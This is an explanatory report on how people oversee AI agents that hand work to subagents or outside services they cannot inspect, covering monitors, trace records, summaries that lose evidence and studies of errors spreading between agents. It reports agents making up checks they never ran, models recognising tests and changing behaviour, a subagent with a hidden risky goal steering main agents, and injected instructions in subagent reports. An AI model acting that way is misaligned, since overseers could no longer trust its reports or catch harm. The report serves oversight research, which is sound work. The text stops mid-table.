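# Oversight of AI Agents Whose Delegated Work They Cannot Inspect

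## How AI agents hand off work and how people oversee them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and continuing until a task is done. Agents can browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. Overseeing them means finding out what they did and whether it was what people wanted. Most oversight depends on reading text, because an agent's instructions, reasoning and commands are usually written as text. But an agent often passes part of its task to another agent or an outside service, or resumes from a stored summary of earlier work. In these cases, it may receive only a short result. The work behind that result is delegated computation, which affects what the agent produces but happens outside the text the agent can read.

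### The loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* does the same for Claude Code. The two designs are similar. A program around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness, not the model, runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call.

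Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude calls a tool that runs the tests, and the output shows three failures. It reads the code and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a message with no tool call: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

A model's context is everything it can use at a given moment, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and the inputs and outputs of every tool call. An agent has "seen" something if it has been in the agent's context. Codex's requests are stateless, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time it queries the model. Every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one call, including the model's own output. One large file can take up thousands of tokens, and Bolin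 notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

### Subagents and outside services

An agent can save space in its context by starting a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task. The main agent, which received the task and will give the final report, starts the subagent through a tool call that contains a written instruction. In Claude Code, the subagent normally begins with a fresh conversation. It loads its own standing instructions and the project's, but none of the main agent's earlier turns. It then runs its own loop, which may involve dozens of files and commands. According to Anthropic's developer guide, those intermediate steps stay inside the subagent, and only its final message goes back. That message enters the main agent's context like any other tool output.

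Subagents are designed to keep their intermediate steps out of the main agent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares them to browser tabs, in which a person can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. If every file and half-finished thought stayed in the main context, the agent would become slower and cost more to run. The main usage figure that Claude Code returns at the end of a job also covers only the main agent's loop, and the total for all the agents is in another field. The business that runs the harness can still keep a record of the subagent's steps, but the main agent doesn't read it.

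Agents also call on services that other organisations run. Codex and Claude Code can both do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A request might go to a database, a weather service or another company's agent. The main agent sees much the same thing in each case, since it sends a request and receives a result.

### Stored memory, compaction and the KV cache

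Long jobs don't fit in a single context window, so agents need stored memory, which is information the system keeps outside the context and loads when needed. This memory is often a file. Claude Code adds a project file named CLAUDE.md to every request, so that file is a good place for rules that must last. A saved conversation can also serve as memory. When a user resumes a session, the harness restores the full context, including the files the agent read and the actions it took.

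If the history grows too long for the context window, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter representation from which the agent continues. Claude Code does this automatically near the limit by summarising older messages and keeping recent ones. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and it gives developers a way to archive the full transcript first. Codex also used a written summary at first, but it now calls an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. One item holds encrypted content that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

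The KV cache is a different kind of store, used to make the model faster. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes sets of numbers, known as keys and values, for each token it processes. The model uses these numbers to produce later tokens, so caching them avoids processing the entire text again each time. Providers can also reuse this computation from one call to the next, which is known as prompt caching. This works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so where possible Codex adds to the end of a conversation and leaves the earlier parts unchanged. When the cache works, Bolin notes, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. A person who opened a KV cache would see only numbers, but in an ordinary agent this hardly matters to an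 overseer, who can still read the text that produced them.

### Four places to look for evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026. The report, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how people oversee AI and how that could become harder. It treats oversight as three jobs: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating when something has gone wrong. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four "oversight surfaces", the parts of a system from which overseers can draw evidence: external actions, chain of thought, internal activations and communication between agents.

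External actions are what an agent does outside the model, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. They are fairly easy to record, because the harness has to carry out each tool call anyway, but harder to interpret. Deleting a customer database looks bad whatever the reason, while a one-line change to how a shop rounds its prices could be a fix, a mistake or sabotage. Taylor, who introduced the report on the forum LessWrong, describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum for oversight, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. The experts disagreed about how much this monitoring could achieve with added safeguards, such as blocking a suspicious action, undoing it, or having the model try again.

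Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. It can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text may be informative. Models have some tendency to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. On hard enough tasks they also have to, because a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must at some point be written out as text and read back in as input. The text then serves as the model's working memory. It is still an incomplete record, since some of the reasoning may take place inside the network without being written out, and the paper recommends using it alongside other safety methods. Not everyone can read the same version, either. In Bolin's example from Codex,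 the harness receives a readable summary of the reasoning together with encrypted content that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

Internal activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. Researchers use them to try to work out what the model is representing, regardless of what it writes. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a chosen property from the activations. According to Taylor, developers have begun to use probes in some commercial systems, but the more advanced techniques are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical work. Both probes and the more advanced techniques require access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

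The last surface, communication between agents, covers the instruction a main agent writes for a subagent, the reply, and any other messages that agents exchange. Today's systems mostly communicate in text and also store their memories in text, which makes both easier to oversee. The full report's abstract instead lists five sources of evidence, including memory architectures and honesty training, with no separate entry for messages between agents. Memory and messages overlap, since a summary written in one session and read in the next serves much the same purpose as a message.

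### Monitors and self-reports

A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning for problems. Very often it is another language model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one leading model monitors another by reading both its actions and the text it uses to plan them.

Some monitors work before an action takes effect. Claude Code has a mode in which a model decides whether to allow tool calls that would otherwise need a person's permission. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can flag a suspicious step, and the system might then block it, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. Other monitors work after the action. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how AI companies do this with the agents they use for their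 own research and engineering. A separate model reads transcripts of what the agents have done and flags anything suspicious, and human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. This review can uncover harm and limit its consequences, but it comes too late to stop the action.

Both kinds of monitor depend on the evidence they receive, much of which comes from the trace, the stored record of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that one should also be able to tell whether the system is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

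A self-report is an agent's own statement about what it did, how and why. In Anthropic's example, Claude's closing message about the three passing tests is a self-report. Many users read only the closing message, which also ends the loop. The basic loop doesn't compare this message with the files or the test results, although a developer can add a check at that point. The check would be easy in Anthropic's example because Claude ran the tests itself, so their output is in its context and in the trace, a few lines above the message.

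### An example: updating a payments library

Suppose an online shop uses a payments library, a package of ready-made code for charging cards, and a new version has come out. On Monday a developer asks an agent to move the shop to the new version, make sure all the tests pass, and check that the licences of any new components allow commercial use. The agent spends the day reading the release notes and rewriting the code that handles refunds. By evening its context is almost full, and the harness compacts the history into a one-page summary.

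On Tuesday the agent continues from that page. It edits two more files, then starts a subagent and tells it to run all the tests. It also sends a list of the new components to another company's licence-checking agent. The subagent replies that all tests pass, and the other company's agent replies that the licences are clear. The main agent then reports to the developer, "all tests pass, licences clear".

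| Part of the job | What the main agent saw directly | What it has only from a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday's edits | The two files, its changes to them, and the results of those tool calls | Nothing |
| Monday's work | The one-page summary | That the refund code is finished and fits the new version |
| Tests | Its instruction to the subagent, and the reply | That the subagent ran the tests and all of them passed |
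| Licences | The list of components it sent, and the reply | That the other company's agent checked the licences and found no problem |

Both halves of the agent's report come from the right-hand column, and they may well be true. If the main agent had run the tests itself, as Claude did in Anthropic's example, the test program's output would be in the middle column, but the agent could have sent the developer exactly the same sentence.

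Some facts are in neither column. The main agent has no record of whether the subagent skipped any tests, or whether some failed at first and passed only on a second run. It also has no record of which licence texts the other agent read, or of what it had itself tried on Monday and given up on, unless the summary mentions it. The shop can look up the subagent's steps if the harness kept them, and Monday's if someone archived the transcript before compaction. It would have to ask the other company about the licence check.

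## What it means for delegated work to be uninspectable

In the payments example, the shop might recover the subagent's steps from a stored log, but only the other company could look into the licence check. Whether a piece of work is inspectable therefore depends on who is looking and what they want to know.

Delegated work is uninspectable, for a given observer and question, if the observer could settle the question only by examining steps of the work and can't examine them with the records, access and time available. Many questions don't require examining the steps. For example, anyone with the shop's code can run the tests to see whether they pass today. But running them now won't show whether the subagent ran them on Tuesday, or how many attempts it needed.

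The definition adapts an idea from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations. In 2004 he called many simulations "epistemically opaque" because most of their steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines the term more precisely. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given X's nature. Humphreys considered most simulations essentially opaque to humans because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations.

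In Humphreys's account, what is relevant depends on the observer. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. The definition used here accounts for that variation through the choice of question. It is also based on what an observer could find out, rather than on what the observer knows, as in Humphreys's account. Otherwise, work would count as uninspectable just because the developer hadn't opened the log yet.

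Much delegated work is opaque only in Humphreys' weaker sense, since a developer could read a subagent's few dozen commands in minutes. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This suits agents well because a system may keep a subagent's commands but not its reasoning. Beisbart (2021) considers Humphreys' definition too narrow and describes opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding.

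### Who can't see the work

The main agent often sees the least of the delegated work. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, and *SemaClaw* (2026), a harness for personal assistants, it receives only the subagent's result, as it does in Claude Code.

A monitor that reads only the main agent's trace has as little information about the subagent as the main agent does. One that reads every subagent's trace as well may have much more, but the evidence is still scattered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning and discussion take place across many contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that audit logs and traces of which step triggered which can't, in general, show what an agent did under a particular delegation. For example,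 if the shop's agent reads a customer file while working on two jobs at once, the log may show the read but not which job it was for.

The deployer, here the shop, can see what its own harness records. The model's provider handles all the text that the model reads and writes, and only the provider can examine the activations, unless the shop runs the model on its own machines. The provider can sometimes read text that the shop can't, such as the encrypted reasoning in Codex. But it may know less than the shop about the consequences of the agent's actions, such as whether the database that the agent changed was a test copy or the live one. None of these four observers can see the licence check, unless the other company uses the same provider.

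### Why they can't see it

The reason matters because it determines the remedy.

| Reason | Example from the shop | What it would take to see the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody recorded it | The harness discards the subagent's steps when the subagent finishes | Nothing will recover these steps, but the harness could keep the next ones |
| Someone recorded it but withholds it | The licence-checking company keeps its agent's log to itself | Permission, a contract or a legal demand |
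| Nobody has read the record | The subagent's log is in storage with thousands of others | Time, or a better way to search and read |
| Nobody can interpret the record | Two agents exchange internal model states, which are long lists of numbers, in place of text | A reliable method of translating the numbers |

*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* draws a similar distinction for systems such as spam filters and credit scores, between opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the nature and scale of machine learning. With agents, the work is often opaque simply because nobody kept a record of it.

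An unread log is a borderline case. If it takes twenty minutes to read and the developer has an hour free, the work is uninspected but still inspectable. If ten thousand such logs arrive every day, most of the work is uninspectable for that developer, although better tools could change this. UK AISI, for example, has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

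Recording more of an agent's work doesn't always make it easier to inspect. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise the water's turbulence or temperature. A complete record of an agent's activations would today be similarly unhelpful for answering most questions an overseer might ask.

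### Three related problems

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer or what it is going to do. An agent that works alone might write unfaithful reasoning even though the developer can read all of it, and a subagent's reasoning might be faithful but sit in a log that nobody opens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats unfaithfulness and uninspectability as separate problems, but they can occur together, since a developer who obtains a subagent's log may find misleading reasoning in it.

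A model also has limited knowledge of its own activations. Taylor and colleagues note that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch if the model is unaware of it, as with some backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). This gap in self-knowledge would exist even if the agent delegated nothing. It is also harder to close, because the harness could paste a subagent's steps into the main agent's context, but activations have no text version.

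In ordinary software abstraction, programmers also constantly call code they have never read. Someone who sorts a list with a library function knows what the function is supposed to do and can check that the list is in order. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) normally uses "delegation" for tasks beyond the level of a subroutine and ties it to a transfer of authority and responsibility. "Run all the tests" is a short instruction, but it leaves the subagent to decide what to do about a failure and whether to mention it.

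The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program: which algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and input data. Knowing the algorithm is usually enough for a sorting function, but an overseer could have a subagent's exact prompt and every line of its harness and still not know what happened on a given run.

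### Testing the definition

A calculator hides its steps, but its work is inspectable enough because the question is nearly always whether the answer is right, and a person can check that by doing the sum again. Humphreys mentions speed as a source of opacity, and Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow. Work done at that speed is still inspectable if someone can go through it afterwards.

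The same tool can be inspectable for one question and not for another. A developer can check whether a compiler has correctly translated source code into machine instructions by testing the program or compiling it again with a different compiler. But if someone has tampered with the compiler so that it adds a malicious instruction that takes effect once a year, ordinary tests would probably miss it, and few developers have time to read the compiler's output.

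When an agent retrieves a document through a search engine, it delegates the search. The agent can read the full text in its context, but it usually can't inspect how the author arrived at a claim, or why the search engine returned this document and left out another.

Sharing weights with a subagent doesn't tell the main agent what the subagent did. *SearchSwarm*'s subagents start with no knowledge of the investigation so far, and the main agent has no access to their investigations. The main agent may be good at guessing what its copy would normally do, but a guess isn't evidence about this run. Shared weights do help a reader who has the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor which uses the agent's own model to predict the agent's output loses nothing by misreading the agent's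 reasoning, but the monitor must have that reasoning to read.

A human expert's advice is uninspectable for most clients. A lawyer can give reasons that another lawyer could judge, but the client usually can't. People rely on such advice every day, so the fact that work is uninspectable doesn't by itself mean that anything is wrong.

### The argument that delegation weakens oversight

The case for concern needs five premises:

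1. Overseers judge an agent's conduct from evidence of what it did.
2. For some bad conduct, the evidence is in the steps of the work and not in the result.
3. Delegation removes steps from the record that the overseer reads and puts a shorter report in their place.
4. The report can't contain more evidence about the conduct than the work did, and it usually contains less.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

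If all five hold, delegation weakens oversight. Few people would dispute that overseers need evidence, but whether the steps contain that evidence depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues observe that people can accept a formal proof or formally verified code from a source they don't trust, because checking the result is enough. Open-ended research is at the other extreme, since a poor search and a thorough one can both end in a confidently worded paragraph.

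Some conduct doesn't show up even in a complete record, whether or not the work was delegated. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a service that handles several customers' data and may have leaked one customer's address to another. If the leaked address looks like any other address, the transcript of that reply is the same whether or not there was a leak. To tell the difference, a monitor would need to compare the reply with a second run on different data.

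The premise about missing steps holds only for some designs. A harness could send every subagent's trace to the monitor, which would then receive the steps that the main agent doesn't see. Monitoring might even be easier, since a subagent with one narrow task can leave a shorter and cleaner trace than an agent that does everything.

The last premise is the most doubtful, because an overseer might check the result independently, repeat the work, or hold someone to account for it. Tomašev and colleagues think that current practice falls short, though this is a judgement of the field rather than a measurement. They describe the work that AI agents hand to one another as "too opaque to support robust oversight" and add that it is hard to tell incompetence from malice in such work.

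### How much a report can contain

The claim that a report can't contain more evidence than the work has a mathematical form. The mutual information between two things, written I(X;Y), is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If they are unrelated, it is zero. Let B be whether the agent behaved badly, C the work, and R the report that comes back. If R depends on B only through C, then

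I(B;R) ≤ I(B;C).

This is the data-processing inequality, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts as "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." The report adds nothing once the work is known, so someone who has both knows exactly as much about B as someone who has only the work. Someone who has only the report can't know more than someone who has both, and therefore can't know more than someone who has only the work.

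The inequality holds even if no one lies. It doesn't imply that short reports are bad, because the two sides are equal if the report keeps everything in the work that bears on B. A single truthful word could do that if the overseer had asked exactly the right question. If a second agent watched the work and added a comment to the report, C would have to include that agent's observations for the condition "only through C" to hold. The overseer may also have evidence besides the report, such as the changed files.

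How much a summary loses depends on which model writes it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one model condenses a long text and another answers questions from the shorter version. It treats the first model as a noisy channel and estimates how much information gets through. A Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and its summaries were 4.6 times as concise. The amount of information that got through strongly predicted how well the whole system performed. However, the study measured how well the summaries supported answering questions, and a summary can do that well while omitting a command that would have worried an overseer.

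Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks and behave badly in 100 of them. A monitor with the full record catches 90 of the bad tasks (90%) and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 good ones (5%).

If the same monitor sees only summaries, and these keep the telling detail in 40 of the 100 bad tasks, it catches 90% of those 40, or 36. The summaries of the other 60 look like those of good tasks, so the monitor flags 5% of them, or 3. Though no less capable than before, it now catches 39 bad tasks instead of 90, and it still raises 45 false alarms. The share of its flags that are correct falls from two thirds to less than half. The mutual information between its verdict and whether a task is bad falls from about 0.27 bits to about 0.06, out of the 0.47 bits needed to remove all doubt.

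### Readers with limited time

The inequality measures only what an ideal reader could extract. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) calls this reader "a perfectly rational observer". Real monitors may extract less because they get tired, run out of context or overlook things.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines a measure of information that takes the reader's abilities into account. Its example is an encrypted message, which in the classical theory contains as much information as the original text because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any real reader, it contains almost none until someone decrypts it. Processing such as decryption can therefore create *usable* information, although it can't create information in the classical sense.

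A good summary can do the same for a monitor. Suppose the full records in the example are so long that the monitor catches only 30 of the 100 bad tasks. The summaries let it catch 39, so they are now the better evidence. If they kept the telling detail in 80 of the bad tasks, the monitor would catch 73. A business would do best to keep the full record and have a separate program write the summary, so that a reviewer can check the original when something looks odd. If the only summary comes from the subagent, the overseer depends on the subagent to include evidence against itself.

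Anwar and colleagues derive a similar ceiling for monitors that read a chain of thought, and identify two reasons real monitors fall short of it. A monitor may misunderstand what the agent's reasoning will lead to, or understand this and still fail to recognise the output as bad. They expect the second to be the larger problem with current models. *The Oversight Gap* divides a monitor's errors into three parts. Some are unavoidable even for a better monitor because the evidence isn't in the input, some occur because the monitor lacks the background knowledge to recognise the evidence, and the rest occur because it fails to use what it has. In Xu's tests, telling monitors what to check removed 61% of the shortfall when the evidence was present and made no difference when it was absent.

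### Trusting experts without seeing their reasoning

If being unable to inspect work is a reason to distrust agents, it might seem to be a reason to distrust doctors too. A patient can't inspect a surgeon's judgement but usually consents to surgery anyway. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher John Hardwig for the point that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others.

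The objection is right that trust can be reasonable without inspection. But trust in experts rests on other things, such as track records, incentives and liability, and even then it is often misplaced. Economists call services "credence goods" when buyers can't tell what they need and may not be able to tell afterwards what they received. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the example of a mechanic who does too little, does more than the car needs, or charges for a new filter without fitting one. It cites a survey in which more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

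Dulleck and colleagues then ran an experiment with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers of such a service. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. In some groups, sellers had to supply a treatment good enough for the buyer's need, a rule the experimenters called liability. In others, sellers had to charge for the treatment they had supplied, or buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or buyers could choose among several sellers. Liability made a crucial difference to how well the market worked. The honest-billing rule had at best a minor effect, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often supplied too little. Real liability is weaker, since courts act after the harm and not always, so the experiment shows the effect of a guarantee that nobody can break.

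AI agents have some of these supports. A track record should be easier to collect for a model than for a surgeon, because a company can run the same model on thousands of tasks with known answers. But the record may not carry over to the model's next version, and AISI reports that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A record also includes only the errors that someone found. Humphreys suggested in 2004 that scientists could treat an opaque computation as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Creel replies that people often have no independent way to check the result, so they need to see some of the process to find its mistakes.

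Agents' incentives also differ from a mechanic's. A mechanic profits from an unnecessary repair, while most current agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, according to Tomašev and colleagues. But a mechanic can lose customers or a licence, and a subagent that ends with its task has nothing comparable to lose. Its training may also have rewarded results that looked right over correct ones.

The largest difference is in liability. Tomašev and colleagues note that when people delegate within an organisation, authority normally comes with responsibility. A chain of agents can separate the two, making it unclear who is to blame. If the licence check in the example was wrong, the shop can't recover its losses from a subagent. It can try to recover them from the other company, but its chances depend on what the two businesses agreed and whether anyone kept a record of the check.

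## What a main agent learns from its subagents

The shop's main agent told a subagent to run all the tests and got back one sentence saying they passed. Readers can follow a handoff like this from start to finish in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of late November 2026.

### The brief

The user's message goes to the main agent, which uses it to write the subagent's instructions, even if the user names the subagent to use. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, these instructions are the only content the main agent passes to the subagent, so Anthropic advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent will need.

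Besides its standing instructions, a subagent usually gets a snapshot of the state of the code. But it lacks the conversation so far, the files the main agent has read, and the notes the main agent has saved from earlier sessions. These gaps are easy to overlook. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes loading coding guidance into a main session and assuming that the subagents would follow it too. They didn't, because the main agent hadn't passed it on.

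Suppose the shop's main agent had noticed on Monday that one refund test sometimes passes by accident. If the main agent leaves this out of the brief, the subagent will treat that test like any other, and the main agent won't be able to tell from the reply that the omission mattered.

Claude can now start forks by default. A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. The copy mostly solves the problem of the incomplete brief, but the main agent still gets back only the fork's final result.

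### The work inside the subagent

Subagents normally run in the background while the main agent carries on. In the payments example, the subagent might run 400 tests, see three fail, change a setting and run them again. If the work is long enough, the harness will compact the subagent's context too.

A subagent can start its own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. In an ordinary terminal session, each subagent waits for those below it, and the main agent receives only the top subagent's summary. Two other agents may therefore have restated a claim from the third layer before the main agent reads it.

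Other parts of the system can see more than the main agent can. If a subagent needs permission for a tool call, Claude Code shows the user the request and names the subagent. In auto mode, the model that approves or blocks tool calls also reviews the subagent's work and final report before the main agent gets the report.

### The final message

Claude Code scans a subagent's report before the main agent reads it. The subagent may have read a web page or file that contains instructions aimed at the main agent, and these could end up in the report. The scan marks text that imitates the harness's messages and puts a warning line above some reports, but it never removes or rewords anything. When the report comes back as the subagent's direct result, Claude Code also adds a header to tell the main agent that instructions or claims of approval inside the report do not carry the user's authority.

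These checks concern where the text came from and what it looks like. They don't establish whether the tests passed.

The harness labels some kinds of failure. Claude Code marks the output as partial if a subagent reaches its turn limit, and it notifies the main agent if a service error ends the run. Otherwise the main agent has the report and, in most cases, an ID it can use to contact the subagent again. The main agent may shorten the report further in its answer to the user, unless the developer tells it to quote the report in full.

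### Opening the full trace

Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript, including the intermediate steps, in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. Compacting the main conversation doesn't affect these files. A developer can open them later, or write a program that receives the subagent's messages while the subagent works. Each message is tagged with the tool call that started the subagent. The shop could therefore find out on Wednesday whether any test failed on the first run, but by the following month the file may have been deleted.

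The main agent can also resume a subagent and ask it follow-up questions, such as whether any test failed the first time. The subagent still has its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning in its context. Its answer is another report, but it can draw on that evidence. Two built-in subagents, one for searching code and one for planning, run only once and can't answer follow-up questions.

### Why the report is short

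Anthropic recommends subagents for running tests and reading logs because these jobs produce a lot of text, which subagents can keep out of the main agent's context. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that he had four subagents changing parts of a .NET application when the main agent suggested checking on them. The tool it used put one subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main context. A second check did the same.

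The transcripts then stayed in the main agent's context for every later turn. Garg notes that the text both takes up space and competes for the model's attention, so a larger context window wouldn't fully solve the problem. His account comes from one incident. The main agent reported that the status checks had used more tokens than all the duplicated work of the four subagents, but he had no token counts to check this.

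Garg added a standing rule that the main agent shouldn't fetch a full transcript to answer a lightweight question. The rule is sensible for getting the work done, but an agent that follows it will rarely look at the evidence behind a report. Another subagent could read the transcript without filling the main agent's context, but the main agent would then be relying on the second subagent's account of the first one's work.

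### How mistakes travel between agents

A subagent can also report something false by mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origins of failure in 95 runs of six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections, and most were attempts to answer research questions. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole record and noted where the earliest relevant error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and when the failure became visible.

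In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 40 of all 95 runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 25, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed.

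The system reused the mistaken information at a median of five recorded points, or hops, between the error's origin and its symptom. Commonly, an agent formed a false belief and passed it to another agent, and the system then acted on it.

In the payments example, the subagent might mistake last week's test log for today's. It would report to the main agent that all tests pass, and the main agent would mark the testing as finished. If the main agent then started a second subagent to release the new version, it would state in the brief, as fact, that the tests had passed. The second subagent would not have a copy of the log and would have no reason to look for it.

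Errors can pass from a manager agent to its subagents as well as from subagents to the manager. In ten of the runs, a manager garbled the task description or replaced it with a different one, so its team never received the real question.

In 68 of the study's 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence reached at least one agent, but no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

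Sending more of the work back to the main agent might therefore help less than hoped. The figures include evidence that reached any agent, so the agent that had it may not have been the one making the decision. But in at least some runs, an agent had what it needed and didn't use it. In 29 runs something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the system changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

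The result is more encouraging for overseers who can read the full record. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who used the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They didn't rerun the tasks with such a reviewer, so the figure is an estimate of how many errors were catchable.

The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs also contain ignored contradictions. No human checked the annotator's judgements, but people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial comparison. Claude's choice of origin was within one step of theirs in 59% of these, and where the two differed, Claude's was usually earlier. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes that reach a live database or a customer.

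A simple text search of the larger collection found that in 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the main agent, and the harness had then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A reader would naturally have taken it for the main agent's conclusion. When an error ends a subagent early, Claude Code never returns that error as the subagent's result.

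### Which subagent the main agent trusts

When two subagents disagree, the main agent has to choose between their reports without having seen the supporting work, though it may know which model wrote each one. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much these model labels matter.

The TrustFork benchmark has 1,890 tasks in which bad advice could lead to harm, such as deleted files or leaked data. The main agent can't change any files itself and has to work through four subagents. One of them has a hidden risky goal, and the other three are on the user's side. Depending on the task, the main agent might see each subagent's model name, whether it is a top-tier or cheaper model, or whether it belongs to the main agent's own model family. Some tasks give false labels, and others give none.

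The main agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and MiniMax M3 and M2.5. All eight ran in the OpenCode harness, and some also ran in two others, OpenClaw and Pi. The 16 combinations of model and harness produced 27,826 valid runs. Another model scored the runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with expert labels on a sample of 96.

With truthful family labels, the main agent obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, so that outsiders appeared to be family and vice versa, it did so in 74.6%. The risky response determined the action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Labels seem to have influenced which subagents the main agent consulted more than whose advice it followed.

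Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but in the paired examples they print, the set of models behind the four subagents changes along with the label. The change in models might account for some of the difference, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The main agents also did badly when subagents disagreed. When another subagent's response contradicted the risky one, the main agent still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 combinations, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. But when the main agent could consult as few subagents as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

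Requiring the main agent to consult all four subagents helped less than one might expect. When one of the four recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. As in the study of failed runs, the main agent often received useful evidence that then had no effect. Timing also made a large difference. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the main agent corrected course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

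Some responses never reached the main agent at all, even though the harness had started every subagent it asked for.

| Harness | Tasks in which the main agent could see a safer response | Tasks with an independent check before acting | Tasks in which the risk spread |
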